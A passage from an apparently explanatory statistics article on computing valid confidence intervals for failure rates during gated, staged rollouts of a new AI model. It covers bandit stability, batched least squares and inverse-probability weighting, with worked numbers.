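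Larger stages narrow the range of true rates to which the table's affected rows apply, but they do not change the numbers in the table. Suppose the true rate is 10 per 100,000 and the gate halts the rollout at 20. With a million candidate conversations in the first stage, the standard error is 1 per 100,000 and the threshold is ten standard errors away, so the gate does not distort the interval. With 10,000 conversations, as in the running example, the standard error is 10 per 100,000 and the threshold is one standard error away. That stage also has too few failures for the normal approximation to hold even with fixed shares.

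If a gate halts a candidate whose failure rate exceeds the incumbent's by more than some tolerance, the difficult case is therefore a true difference close to that tolerance, rather than equal failure rates as with a bandit. A ramp with several gates has one such region for each decision.

### Stable and unstable algorithms

If the allocation rule causes the normal approximation to fail, a developer could choose a rule that keeps the approximation valid. Researchers have recently worked out which bandit algorithms are stable when versions are tied. They judge an algorithm by its *regret*, which in a safety rollout is the expected number of extra failures caused by sending some traffic to a worse version.

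UCB-1, the standard upper confidence bound rule, is stable. It adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\log T/N}$ to a version's average reward, where $T$ is the total number of conversations and $N$ is the number that version has received so far. In a rollout of 3,000,000 conversations, this bonus is about 5.5 standard errors if outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The bonus is much larger than the chance differences between tied versions, which are usually about one standard error. Whichever version has less data therefore soon gets the next conversation, which keeps the sample sizes close together.

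However, UCB-1's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable order, $\sqrt T$, by a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$. A family of refined rules, the best known being MOSS, removes this factor by shrinking the bonus for versions that already have plenty of data. When two versions have each received a quarter of the planned traffic, the MOSS bonus is only 0.8 standard errors, so chance differences can outweigh it. Praharaj and Khamaru proved that nine rules of this kind are unstable when all versions are identical. With two identical versions, one has a fixed positive probability of receiving at least three-quarters of the traffic, however long the experiment runs. In simulations with two identical versions and 10,000 observations, the ordinary intervals' coverage was substantially below the stated level under all nine rules.

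Plain Thompson sampling is also unstable when the best versions are tied. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, trace this to a feedback loop in which the noise that enters the final estimate also determines later sample sizes. The algorithm draws a random score for each version from a normal distribution around its average and picks the version with the best score. They weaken the loop either by multiplying the variance of these draws by a factor that grows slowly with $T$ or by adding a bonus for versions with little data. Both remedies are forms of *optimism* because they make versions with little data more likely to be picked. Under either one, the tied versions end up with equal shares of traffic, and the ordinary interval is valid in the limit.

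In theory, the inflation factor can grow arbitrarily slowly, but in practice its size matters. Yan and Zhong simulated six versions, three of them tied for best. A factor of $(1+\log\log T)^2$ brought coverage close to 95%, smaller factors could leave it too low, and larger ones mostly added regret. For 3,000,000 conversations, $(1+\log\log T)^2$ is about 14. With two tied versions and an even first stage, that factor would keep each version's share of second-stage traffic between 37% and 63% in the middle 80% of repetitions, compared with 10% to 90% under plain Thompson sampling.

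Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, modified EXP3, an algorithm that gradually moves traffic towards versions with lower losses. When two versions are tied, every split between them gives the same expected loss, so nothing pulls EXP3 towards any particular split. They added a penalty that rises steeply as any version's share approaches zero, which leaves a single best split. In a simulation of three identical versions, each one's share concentrated around one third. Halder and colleagues also bounded how far the estimate's distribution is from normal after a finite number of observations, whereas most earlier work had described only the limit.

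Praharaj and Khamaru asked in November 2025 whether any optimistic rule could be stable and still achieve the lowest possible order of regret. Halder and colleagues proved that no algorithm whose regret stays below a constant times $\sqrt T$ can satisfy their version of the stability condition, which is somewhat stronger than Lai and Wei's. The unavoidable increase in regret is modest, because their own algorithm exceeds the regret of EXP3 by at most a power of $\log T$. In a rollout, somewhat more users would encounter the worse version, but the developer could calculate the interval in the ordinary way.

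Giving up stability can widen the interval more when the allocation depends on features of each conversation, such as its topic or language. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (Praharaj and Khamaru, 2025) reports that, with $d$ features and $T$ conversations, an interval valid under any such allocation rule must in the worst case be wider than the ordinary one by a factor of order $\sqrt{d\log T}$. For ten features and 3,000,000 conversations, that expression is about 12. The paper offers a stable algorithm that avoids this widening, with regret close to the best possible.

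All these algorithms update after every observation, which limits how far the results apply to a staged rollout. UCB-1 keeps tied versions in balance because it can react as soon as one falls behind. When the developer fixes the split for a million conversations at a time, any imbalance lasts until the stage ends. This is why Zhang and colleagues could prove that a UCB rule is unstable in two large stages even though UCB-1 is stable. Wang and colleagues' results for tied versions under UCB rules show that convergence can also be slow.

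A developer may not need every sample size to be predictable. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (Shen, Zenati and colleagues, 2026) introduced *directional stability*, which requires predictability only in the part of the data that matters for the quantity of interest. *Thompson sampling* (Han, 2026) fully describes how the Thompson sampling algorithm divides its traffic. According to Shen and colleagues' summary of that result, the sample size of every clearly worse version is predictable, but tied best versions split their traffic in proportions that remain random. The ordinary interval is therefore valid for a clearly worse version's failure rate, but not necessarily for those of the tied versions.

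In the running example, the candidate finishes with 10,000 to 610,000 conversations, depending on the gates, and the incumbent with 2,390,000 to 2,990,000. The incumbent's largest possible sample is only about a quarter larger than its smallest, so the gates do little harm to the interval for its failure rate. The candidate's largest possible sample is 61 times its smallest, which affects both the interval for its failure rate and the interval for the margin.

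## Can each stage be analysed separately and then combined?

The candidate's total sample size is unpredictable because decisions between stages change its share of traffic. Within each stage, the developer sets the share in advance and keeps it fixed. Zhang and colleagues' batched ordinary least squares estimator (BOLS) relies on this. With two versions, the least-squares estimate of the margin is the difference between their measured failure rates. BOLS calculates this difference separately for each stage, divides it by that stage's standard error, and then combines the results.

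### One standardised margin per stage

Suppose that stage $t$ has $n_t$ conversations, of which $N_{1,t}$ go to the candidate and $N_{0,t}$ to the incumbent. Let $\hat\Delta_t$ be the candidate's measured failure rate in that stage minus the incumbent's. (Zhang and colleagues' printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which only changes the sign.) If single outcomes have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ under both versions, the standard error of $\hat\Delta_t$ is

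$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_{1,t}}+\frac{1}{N_{0,t}}}=\frac{\sigma}{w_t},\qquad w_t=\sqrt{\frac{N_{0,t}N_{1,t}}{n_t}}.$$

The number $w_t$ measures how informative the stage is. It is largest when the traffic is split evenly and small when one version gets little. If $\Delta$ is the true margin, the stage's standardised error is

$$Z_t=\frac{w_t(\hat\Delta_t-\Delta)}{\sigma}.$$

Given everything that happened before stage $t$, the share is a known number and the stage is an ordinary randomised experiment. If the stage is large, its standardised error $Z_t$ is therefore approximately standard normal, whether earlier results led the developer to choose a share of 1% or 50%. Because this distribution is approximately the same whatever the earlier results were, the stages' standardised errors are approximately independent, even though the shares depend on earlier results.

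The proof uses the same central limit theorem for martingale differences as the argument for stable allocations. Dividing by each stage's standard error makes every stage contribute the same variance, whatever its share, which meets the theorem's condition on the accumulated variance. The theory applies to a fixed number of stages as each stage grows.

### The interval for a constant margin

With $T$ stages, the sum of the $Z_t$ divided by $\sqrt T$ is approximately standard normal. It therefore lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of repetitions, and solving for $\Delta$ gives the interval

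$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\hat\Delta_t}{\sum_t w_t}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96\,\sigma\sqrt T}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

In the running example, $\sigma$ is about 0.01. If the ramp runs to the end, the stages enter as follows:

| Stage | Candidate share | $w_t$ | Standard error of the stage's margin, per 100,000 | Weight in BOLS | Weight by precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.5 | 10.1 | 11% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 300 | 3.3 | 33% | 26% |
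| 3 | 50% | 500 | 2.0 | 56% | 71% |

The half-width is $1.96\times0.01\times\sqrt3/899.5$, or 3.8 per 100,000. If the developer had fixed the shares in advance, the best combination of the three stage margins would weight each by its precision, $w_t^2$, and the half-width would be 3.3 per 100,000. BOLS gives the first stage too much weight for its precision, which widens the interval as much as discarding 23% of the data would. If every stage had the same size and split, BOLS would not widen the interval.

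The simple pooled interval for this example has a half-width of 2.8 per 100,000. It is narrower because pooling also compares the candidate's conversations in one stage with the incumbent's in another, which is valid only if failure rates do not change between stages.

### Why the weights must be fixed in advance

Any weighted average of the stage margins has a standardised error of the form $\sum_t c_tZ_t$, where the squares of the coefficients $c_t$ sum to one. Weighting by precision means setting $c_t=w_t/\sqrt{\sum_s w_s^2}$. In a fixed ramp, the coefficients are constants and the sum is normal. In a gated ramp, the first stage's coefficient depends on the later shares, which depend on the first stage's results.

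If the candidate starts well and the ramp runs to the end, the first stage's error gets a coefficient of 0.17. If it starts badly and the developer keeps it at 1% throughout, the coefficient is 0.58. The first stage's error therefore counts more than three times as much after an unlucky start as after a lucky one, and the combined error is neither centred on zero nor normal. *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments* (2025) instead derives the limiting distribution when the second stage's weight depends on the first stage's results.

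BOLS sets every coefficient to $1/\sqrt T$. Other constants are equally valid if the developer chooses them before the rollout, as Kemper and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Inference for Batched Adaptive Experiments*, point out. The estimate is then $\sum_t c_tw_t\hat\Delta_t/\sum_t c_tw_t$, with half-width $1.96\,\sigma/\sum_t c_tw_t$. A developer could, for instance, choose the coefficients that would be best if the ramp went to plan, which here are 0.17, 0.51 and 0.85. The extreme choice is to use only the last stage. The half-widths per 100,000 are:

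| Coefficients | Ramp runs to the end | Candidate stays at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (BOLS) | 3.8 | 11.4 |
| Best for the planned ramp | 3.3 | 13.0 |
| Last stage only | 3.9 | 19.7 |

Coefficients based on the plan recover all the lost precision if the ramp succeeds, but widen the interval by 14% if the candidate never gets past a 1% share. They seem a better default than equal coefficients for a ramp whose shares rise this steeply.

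The shares still influence the estimate, since the $w_t$ remain in its formula. Kemper and Rostam-Afschar show that the estimate can be biased and need not be normally distributed, even in large samples. The interval is still valid because its width varies along with the estimate, and the error divided by the half-width has a predictable distribution. A report should therefore give the interval and not just an estimate with a standard error, because readers would assume that the estimate is normally distributed.

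### The same idea in clinical trials

Medical statisticians had already solved much of this problem for trials that change course halfway. They calculate a p-value from each stage's own patients and combine the p-values by a rule fixed beforehand. The *inverse-normal* rule, as *Sample Size Reassessment and Hypothesis Testing in Adaptive Survival Trials* gives it for two stages, is

$$Z=c_1\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_1)+c_2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_2),\qquad c_1^2+c_2^2=1,$$

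where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are one-sided p-values and $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into the matching point on the normal curve. If each stage uses a normal test, $\Phi^{-1}(1-p_t)$ is just that stage's Z-score, so BOLS is the inverse-normal rule with equal coefficients. *Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs* uses the same rule for trials with several treatments and outcomes.

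The justification is the same as for $Z_t$. *Adaptive enrichment trials* considers trials that may restrict the second stage to a subgroup of patients. If the treatment has no effect, the second stage's Z-score is standard normal whether or not the trial restricts enrolment, so it is independent of the first stage's. More generally, each stage's p-value must be uniform between 0 and 1, or tend to be larger, given the earlier p-values, a condition called *p-clud*. In practice this holds only approximately, in large samples, according to *Adaptive seamless clinical trials using early outcomes for treatment or subgroup selection*. *Familywise error control in multi‐armed response‐adaptive trials* applies a similar principle one patient at a time, in trials where earlier results influence each new patient's treatment.

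Zhang and colleagues say they needed a new theorem because earlier proofs dealt with two-stage trials and required either a countable list of possible adaptations or a known distribution of outcomes. Thompson sampling can set a share to any number between 0 and 1, and nobody knows the distribution of outcomes exactly. Their result covers any fixed number of stages without either requirement.

To turn a combination test into an interval, the analyst tests every possible value of the margin and keeps those the test does not reject. The stage-wise tests need not rely on a normal approximation, so a developer can use exact tests when failures are rare.

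### When failures are yes-or-no outcomes

Safety data most obviously violate the equal-variance condition. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$, is almost exactly $p$ when failures are rare, so if a candidate fails twice as often as the incumbent, its outcomes have about twice the variance.

The mistake matters most when shares are very unequal. In stage 1, the incumbent handles 99% of the conversations, so an estimate of the common variance comes almost entirely from the incumbent, while the uncertainty in the margin comes almost entirely from the candidate. Suppose the incumbent fails in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and the candidate in 20. The formula then understates the standard error of the stage's margin by 29%. If the ramp runs to the end with shares fixed at the planned values, the 95% BOLS interval covers the true margin only about 88% of the time. Coverage rises to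 98% if the candidate instead fails half as often as the incumbent, so the original interval is less reliable when the candidate is the less safe model.

Kemper and Rostam-Afschar replace the common $\sigma$ with separate variances, which the analyst estimates within each stage. If stage $t$ gives an estimate of $a_t$ for the candidate and $b_t$ for the incumbent, the standard error of its margin becomes

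$$e_t=\sqrt{a_t/N_{1,t}+b_t/N_{0,t}},$$

and the interval keeps its form, with $1/e_t$ in place of $w_t/\sigma$. They tested both versions in simulations with 25 stages of 500 observations. When one arm's outcomes had four times the other's standard deviation and the true margin was zero, the original statistic rejected the truth 17% of the time instead of 5%. With yes-or-no outcomes and success rates of 70% and 40%, it did so about 6% of the time. The corrected statistic stayed close to 5% in both cases.

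Success rates of 70% and 40% give similar variances, 0.21 and 0.24, which explains the small error. Rare failures cause larger errors in the original method, as the example of doubled failure rates shows, but they can cause even larger ones in the correction. In stage 1 of the running example, the candidate has no failures 37% of the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, and the formula gives a standard error of 1 per 100,000 for a margin whose real standard error is 10. The smallest sample of candidate conversations then receives 55% of the total weight. If the other two stages produce exactly the expected counts, the interval runs from −7.4 to −3.7 per 100,000, and the developer concludes that an ordinary candidate is much safer than the incumbent.

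If each version's variance is the same in every stage, Kemper and Rostam-Afschar allow estimating it from all stages together. With 60 candidate failures in the whole rollout, this restores the first stage's proper standard error and gives an interval of about −1.1 plus or minus 3.8 per 100,000. But the normal approximation is still poor for the first stage, where the failure count has a mean of one. That stage contributes a third of the combined statistic's variance with equal coefficients, but only 3% with the coefficients for the planned ramp.

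### Assignment, floors and stage sizes

BOLS also requires random assignment of conversations within each stage, with each version's share of traffic fixed for the whole stage. The running example meets this condition, but a ramp that opens one country after another does not, because the two versions then serve different users.

Every version must also keep some traffic. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the minimum share may shrink as the stage grows, but more slowly than $1/n$, so that each version's number of conversations still grows without limit. A share of 1% easily meets this condition. However, the theorem holds the failure rate constant as the stage grows, and the approximation depends on the number of failures. Ten thousand conversations are plenty if one in ten fails, but far too few if one in ten thousand does, because only about one failure is then expected.

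Stages may differ in size, but Zhang and colleagues require the sizes to be independent of the results. The clinical methods are less strict, and investigators can choose the second stage's size after seeing the first stage's results. Under either approach, a developer can't extend a stage because its own results look promising or unclear, since the stage would then no longer be an ordinary fixed-sample experiment.

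### What happens when the developer halts

BOLS also needs the number of stages to be fixed in advance, which is a problem for a gated ramp. In a two-stage rollout with a true margin of zero, a developer who intervenes when the first stage's estimated margin is more than two standard errors above zero will do so in 2.3% of repetitions. BOLS keeps its 95% coverage if the developer intervenes by holding the candidate at a low share for the second stage. But if the developer instead withdraws the candidate and reports the first stage alone, every interval from those repetitions misses the true margin, and overall coverage falls to 93.5%.

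Even in the version that keeps the candidate running, the 95% coverage is an average over all rollouts. The interval covers the true margin for 95.7% of the candidates that pass the gate but only 65% of those held back. Chen and Andrews (2023), in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, require coverage to hold given the shares and number of stages that actually occurred. Analysing only the last stage is the simplest way to achieve this. It works however the developer chose the earlier shares, including by unrecorded human judgement, as long as the developer decides before the last stage that it will be the last. They proved that no method with this guarantee can do better without restrictions on how people make these decisions.

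In the running example, the last-stage interval discards two-thirds of the traffic, but if the ramp reaches 50% its half-width is 3.9 per 100,000, barely more than the 3.8 of BOLS. The interval is much wider if the candidate stays at 1%, and a developer who withdraws the candidate immediately after a bad stage can't use it. That developer would have to decide to stop and then run one more stage, exposing more users to a version that already looks unsafe.

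Chen and Andrews found that if every decision depends only on differences between versions, the analysis can use one additional number from the earlier stages. With equal variances, that number is the failure rate of all earlier traffic, both versions combined. Since most of this traffic went to the incumbent, it mainly makes the estimate of the incumbent's rate more precise, and the half-width in the running example falls to about 3.2. The method does not apply if a gate halts at a set number of candidate failures, because the gate then depends on the candidate's failure rate and not only on the difference. The method also requires both failure rates to stay constant over time.

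### Changing failure rates and changing margins

BOLS needs only the margin to be constant across stages. In the earlier example, two equally safe versions had failure rates that rose from stage to stage, and the pooled comparison showed a false difference of 5 per 100,000. The margin within each stage is zero, so the BOLS estimate is also zero, and its confidence interval has a half-width of 4.0 if the analyst estimates the variance separately in each stage.

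The margin may well change when failure rates do. If a candidate always fails 20% more often than the incumbent, its margin is 1 per 100,000 when the incumbent's failure rate is 5 per 100,000, and 3 per 100,000 when that rate is 15. The BOLS estimate is then an average of different margins, with weights that depend on the traffic shares. Kemper and Rostam-Afschar note that under adaptive allocation this average differs from one repetition to the next, so an interval for it is hard to interpret.

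Zhang and colleagues instead give each stage its own interval, with a larger multiplier so that all the intervals contain their true values at once in at least 95% of repetitions. For three stages, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.39. In the running example, the half-widths are 24 per 100,000 in the first stage, 8.0 in the second and 4.8 in the third. A developer who mainly cares about the latest conditions loses little by using separate intervals.

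### How BOLS compares with other estimators

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods in the earlier simulation with 25 observations per stage, in which the ordinary pooled test produced too many false positives. They ran the simulation 100,000 times, with outcomes of equal variance. For stages this small, BOLS used a cutoff larger than 1.96, derived from Student's t-distribution.

One alternative to BOLS was an adaptively weighted form of inverse probability weighting, which gives less influence to outcomes from stages with extreme shares. It also raised too many false alarms in short experiments, and BOLS was more reliable below about 300 total observations. From 500 observations, the weighted method's error rate was correct. With a true margin of a quarter of a standard deviation, the weighted method always detected the difference slightly more often than BOLS. However, this comparison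 used cutoffs calibrated on simulated data without a difference. That correction is unavailable in a real rollout because the right cutoff depends on unknown failure rates.

*Accurate Inference in Adaptive Linear Models* (Deshpande, Mackey and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other method compared, W-decorrelation, for analysts who don't know the assignment probabilities. It starts from the ordinary estimate and adds a weighted sum of the differences between outcomes and that estimate. It sets each weight before using the outcome, so chance in an outcome cannot affect that outcome's weight. A tuning constant, $\lambda$, trades bias against variance. In the simulations, W-decorrelation had a reliable false alarm rate but detected real differences far less often than BOLS or the adaptively weighted method.

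Zhang and colleagues traced this weakness to the weights. With two versions, the $i$-th outcome of a version gets the weight $r(1-r)^{i-1}$, where $r=1/(\lambda+1)$, so later outcomes count for less. The estimate is about as noisy as an average of $2\lambda+1$ conversations, however many more there are. In a version of the running example that guarantees the candidate 1% of every stage, their rule sets $\lambda$ to about 2,000. The candidate's estimated failure rate would then be as noisy as one from 4,000 conversations, too few to expect even one failure. If a ramp collects most of its candidate data at the end, W-decorrelation gives very little weight to most of that data.

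The ranking changed when the failure rates of both arms drifted but the margin stayed constant. BOLS still had the correct false alarm rate, which the other methods don't guarantee, and it detected real differences much more often. When the margin itself changed, Zhang and colleagues used a different test, which adds up the squared standardised margins of all stages. This test performed poorly when the margin was constant, but far better than the alternatives when positive and negative margins nearly cancelled out over the experiment.

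## Can weighting by assignment probability give a valid interval?

BOLS gives an interval for the margin, but a rollout also requires an interval for the candidate's failure rate on all traffic. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) is the standard way to estimate this rate when the candidate's share of traffic changes over time. It counts a failure from a stage with a 1% share as 100 failures, because each candidate conversation in that stage represents about 100 conversations overall. IPW requires random assignment and recorded assignment probabilities that are all above zero.

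### Unbiased scores

Number the conversations in the rollout from 1 to $T$. Let $e_t$ be the probability, given everything that happened earlier, that conversation $t$ goes to the candidate. Let $W_t$ be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_t$ be 1 if the conversation contains a failure. If $p$ is the candidate's failure rate, the IPW score and its average given the past are

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{W_t}{e_t}\,Y_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_t\mid\text{past}]=\frac{e_t\,p}{e_t}=p.$$

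The calculation works because assignment is random. Given the past, whether a conversation goes to the candidate is independent of whether the candidate would fail in it.

*Augmented* IPW (AIPW) adds a prediction $m_t$ of the failure rate, which the analyst makes from earlier data only:

$$\Gamma_t=m_t+\frac{W_t}{e_t}\,(Y_t-m_t),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\Gamma_t\mid\text{past}]=m_t+(p-m_t)=p.$$

The prediction cancels out on average, so even a bad one causes no bias. A good one reduces the variance of the score, which is

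$$\frac{p(1-p)}{e_t}+\frac{1-e_t}{e_t}\,(m_t-p)^2.$$

With $m_t=0$, this is the variance of the simple IPW score. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the second term is about 10,000 times smaller than the first, so even a perfect prediction barely reduces the variance. Augmentation matters far more if the analyst estimates the rate of safe conversations, which is 99.99%. Simple IPW would then be about a hundred times noisier in the running example, because a chance surplus of candidate conversations would raise the estimate. With an accurate prediction, AIPW is equally precise for both rates.

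Each score has expected value $p$ given the past, so the plain average of all $T$ scores is unbiased under any traffic rule that keeps the probabilities above zero. Hadad and colleagues point out that this unbiasedness depends on dividing by a number fixed in advance. The raw failure rate divides by the candidate's number of conversations, which depends on earlier failures.

### Why the plain average need not be normal

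Given the shares, the variance of the plain average is about $p/T^2$ times the sum of the $1/e_t$. In the running example, that sum is 112 million if the ramp runs to the end but 300 million if the gate holds the candidate at 1% throughout. Random variation in the first stage can therefore determine how variable the later scores are. Over many repetitions, the estimate follows a mixture of narrower and wider distributions, as in the earlier example where one version got 90% of later traffic and the other 10%.

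Weighting can even make an estimate non-normal when the ordinary sample mean (for failures, the raw failure rate) is normal. Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, consider two equally good versions that share traffic evenly during a short trial. The leader then gets a fixed larger share for the rest of the experiment. Even if the trial is a negligible part of the experiment, the plain IPW estimate converges to a mixture of two normal distributions, one for each possible winner. The sample mean stays normal in this case because dividing by the actual sample size adjusts for the unequal amounts of data. But if the trial takes up half the experiment, the sample mean isn't normal either.

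### Making the variance predictable

Hadad and colleagues replaced the plain average with a weighted one,

$$\hat p_h=\frac{\sum_t h_t\Gamma_t}{\sum_t h_t},$$

in which the weight $h_t$ may depend on the past but not on conversation $t$ itself. Their main requirement, called *variance convergence*, is that

$$\frac{\sum_t h_t^2/e_t}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t h_t^2/e_t\right]}\to 1.$$

The numerator is proportional to the accumulated variance of the weighted scores. With equal weights, it is the sum that came to 112 or 300 million, so the ratio approaches 1 only if the gate's decisions are predictable.

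Their solution is to choose weights that make the numerator exactly 1 in every repetition. They compare this to breaking a stick. The whole stick is the total variance, and before each conversation the analyst breaks off a fraction $\lambda_t$ of what is left:

$$\frac{h_t^2}{e_t}=\lambda_t\left(1-\sum_{s<t}\frac{h_s^2}{e_s}\right),\qquad \lambda_T=1.$$

The last conversation takes the remainder, so the pieces always add up to 1, whatever the shares were.

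The simplest choice is $\lambda_t=1/(T-t+1)$. The first conversation takes $1/T$ of the stick. The second takes $1/(T-1)$ of the remaining $(T-1)/T$, which is again $1/T$, and so on. Every conversation thus gets an equal piece, and solving for the weight gives

$$h_t=\sqrt{e_t/T}.$$

These square-root weights reduce the influence of scores from stages with a small share. A failure at a 1% share counts 10 times as much as one at a 100% share, instead of 100 times.

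The 95% interval is

$$\hat p_h\pm1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t h_t^2(\Gamma_t-\hat p_h)^2}}{\sum_t h_t}.$$

The estimate has a small bias because the sum of the weights depends on earlier results. In the running example, the first stage gets 9% of the weight if the ramp runs to the end but 33% if the candidate stays at 1%, so an unlucky start still counts for more than a lucky one. The bias disappears in large samples. As with BOLS, the error divided by its estimated standard error is approximately normal, even though the estimate alone may not be.

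The theorem assumes that each version's failure rate is constant and that the developer fixed $T$ in advance. (For developers who check results as they arrive, *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* proposes confidence sequences.) It also limits how fast a version's share may fall. For some constants $C>0$ and $\alpha<1$, the share must satisfy

$$e_t\ge C\,t^{-\alpha}.$$

A floor of $\tfrac13t^{-0.7}$ guarantees a version about 35 of the first 100,000 conversations on average. With a floor of $\tfrac13t^{-1}$, it might get only four, and weighting can't make up for so little data. Bandit algorithms that minimise regret as far as possible cut the shares of worse versions too quickly to meet this condition. A constant floor such as 1% meets it easily.

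### Better weights than the square root

Square-root weights are valid but not the most precise. If the shares were known in advance, setting $h_t$ proportional to $e_t$ would minimize the variance and nearly reproduce the sample mean. But the analyst would have to know the future shares to get those proportions from stick-breaking.

Hadad and colleagues therefore guess the future from two scenarios. In one, the version's share stays high. In the other, it falls as fast as the floor allows. Their *two-point* scheme averages the fractions that suit the two scenarios:

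$$\lambda_t=e_t\,\frac{1}{T-t+1}+(1-e_t)\,\frac{t^{-\alpha}}{t^{-\alpha}+\dfrac{T^{1-\alpha}-t^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}}.$$

The scheme weights the first scenario by the current share $e_t$ because, under Thompson sampling, that share is the probability that the version is best. When a version's share is low, the scheme allocates more of the variance to early conversations, before the share falls further.

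For a rollout with a constant floor, $\alpha$ is zero, the two fractions are equal and the scheme reduces to square-root weights. The scheme also doesn't cover a share that rises, as it does in a successful ramp. A developer with a planned ramp can do better by dividing the variance according to the planned shares, which gives the three stages 2%, 16% and 82%. These weights fall outside the range of $\lambda_t$ that Hadad and colleagues' simple rule allows, because early conversations get less than an equal part of the variance. The underlying conditions of their theorem still hold if the number of stages is fixed and every share stays above a constant floor. Dividing the variance this way is the same idea as fixing the BOLS coefficients according to the plan.

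### The running example

Suppose the ramp runs to the end, and take its shares of 1%, 10% and 50% as given. The candidate's true failure rate is 10 per 100,000, and the table gives rates and standard errors per 100,000.

| | Plain IPW | Square-root weights | Sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of stages 1, 2 and 3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 9%, 28%, 63% | 2%, 16%, 82% |
| Variance from stages 1, 2 and 3 | 89%, 9%, 2% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2%, 16%, 82% |
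| Standard error | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Half-width of 95% interval | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Average estimate if the true rate rises from 5 to 10 to 15 | 10.0 | 12.7 | 14.0 |

The plain IPW estimate is nearly three times as noisy as the sample mean, because almost 90% of its variance comes from a stage where only about one failure is expected. But it is unbiased for the failure rate on all traffic, even if that rate changes between stages. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) proves guarantees for intervals based on IPW and AIPW without assuming that users are independent draws from one unchanging population. These guarantees cannot cover every traffic rule, because under some rules the plain IPW estimate is not normally distributed.

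Square-root weights give an interval that stays valid when the gate reacts to failures, though it is 20% wider than the ordinary one. But they require a constant failure rate. In the last row of the table, they give an estimate of 12.7, while the rate is 10 on all traffic and 14 on the traffic the candidate received.

The sample mean has the smallest standard error, but its interval is reliable only if the allocation is fixed or stable. Weights based on the planned ramp give the same standard error, 1.3, when the ramp goes to plan, and they remain valid when it doesn't. If the candidate stays at 1% throughout, the planned-ramp weights have a standard error of 7.0, compared with 5.8 for the other three methods, which are identical in that case. For a planned ramp with a stable failure rate, the planned-ramp weights are the best of the four methods.

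### The margin

An analyst can estimate the margin in two ways. The first is to compute a weighted estimate for each version and subtract. With square-root weights, the half-width in the running example is 3.3 per 100,000. Hadad and colleagues found this approach more powerful in their experiments, but their proof requires the ratio of the two estimated variances to converge to a constant. In the running example, the candidate's variance is about 6 times the incumbent's if the ramp finishes and 99 times if the candidate stays at 1%, so the condition fails when chance decides which of these happens.

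The second way avoids this condition by subtracting the two versions' scores for each conversation and then weighting the differences. If both versions' outcomes have the same variance, the variance of the difference is proportional to $1/e_t+1/(1-e_t)$, so weights proportional to $\sqrt{e_t(1-e_t)}$ keep every conversation's contribution equal. When stages are equally large, these are the BOLS weights, and the half-width is again 3.8. Hadad and colleagues suggest that this version may also work better when failure rates change over time. For the margin in a gated ramp, weighting therefore adds little to BOLS, and it is mainly useful for the interval for the candidate's own failure rate.

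### Simulations with Thompson sampling

Hadad and colleagues tested these intervals on three versions with up to 100,000 observations per experiment. Thompson sampling set the traffic shares, with the floor of $\tfrac13t^{-0.7}$ described above. Each reward was the version's true average plus uniform noise between −1 and 1. The true averages were all 1 in the first setting, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 in the second, and 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 in the third.

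The ordinary interval around the sample mean covered the true value far too rarely when the versions were equal or close. The sample mean was most biased in the middle setting, where the algorithm typically collected data on the worst version for a while and then dropped it. When the versions differed greatly, the algorithm dropped the worst one so quickly that most of the data on that version came from the early period, when sampling was less adaptive.

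The unweighted AIPW estimate was unbiased but had a large error and wide intervals, and its standardised error was far from normal when all versions were equal. Both weighted estimates had roughly correct coverage. The two-point scheme gave narrower intervals than square-root weights because it gave less weight to rare observations with very large inverse probabilities. W-decorrelation also had correct coverage but was much more variable.

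The comparison also included a non-asymptotic interval around the sample mean, which is valid for any sample size and assignment rule, and each time the data are checked. It covered the true value more often than necessary and was often wide, even though the simulation supplied the range and variance of the outcomes, which a developer might not know. Hadad and colleagues recommend either this interval or the two-point scheme, depending on whether the end of the experiment is fixed. The sample mean often had a smaller average error than the weighted estimates.

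In the setting with large differences, the worst version received only about 50 of the 100,000 observations, but the weighted intervals still had roughly correct coverage. This result does not carry over to safety failures. An average of 50 uniformly distributed outcomes is close to normal, whereas 50 conversations with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 have a 99.5% chance of containing no failure.

The running example has the same problem in its first stage, where the candidate has no failures 37% of the time. When that happens and the other stages produce exactly their expected counts, the plain IPW estimate is 6.7 per 100,000, and its estimated standard error shrinks from 3.5 to 1.2. The resulting interval, 4.4 to 8.9, excludes the true rate of 10. With square-root weights, the interval is 6.6 to 11.6. These weights limit the effect of a nearly empty stage, but the interval still relies on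 a normal approximation.

### Shares that depend on the prompt

A developer may want to keep a new model away from sensitive conversations at first, or let a router choose a model for each prompt. The assignment probability then depends on the conversation's features as well as on past results. An algorithm that learns such an assignment rule from outcomes is called a *contextual bandit*.

The raw failure rate is now misleading even if the rule never changes. Suppose 10% of conversations are sensitive, and both versions fail in 82 per 100,000 of these and 2 per 100,000 of the rest, for an overall rate of 10 per 100,000. If the candidate gets 10% of the sensitive conversations and 50% of the others, its raw failure rate is 3.7 per 100,000, while the incumbent's is 15.3. IPW corrects this by counting each of the candidate's failures ten times in sensitive conversations and twice in the others,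 which gives an average estimate of 10 per 100,000.

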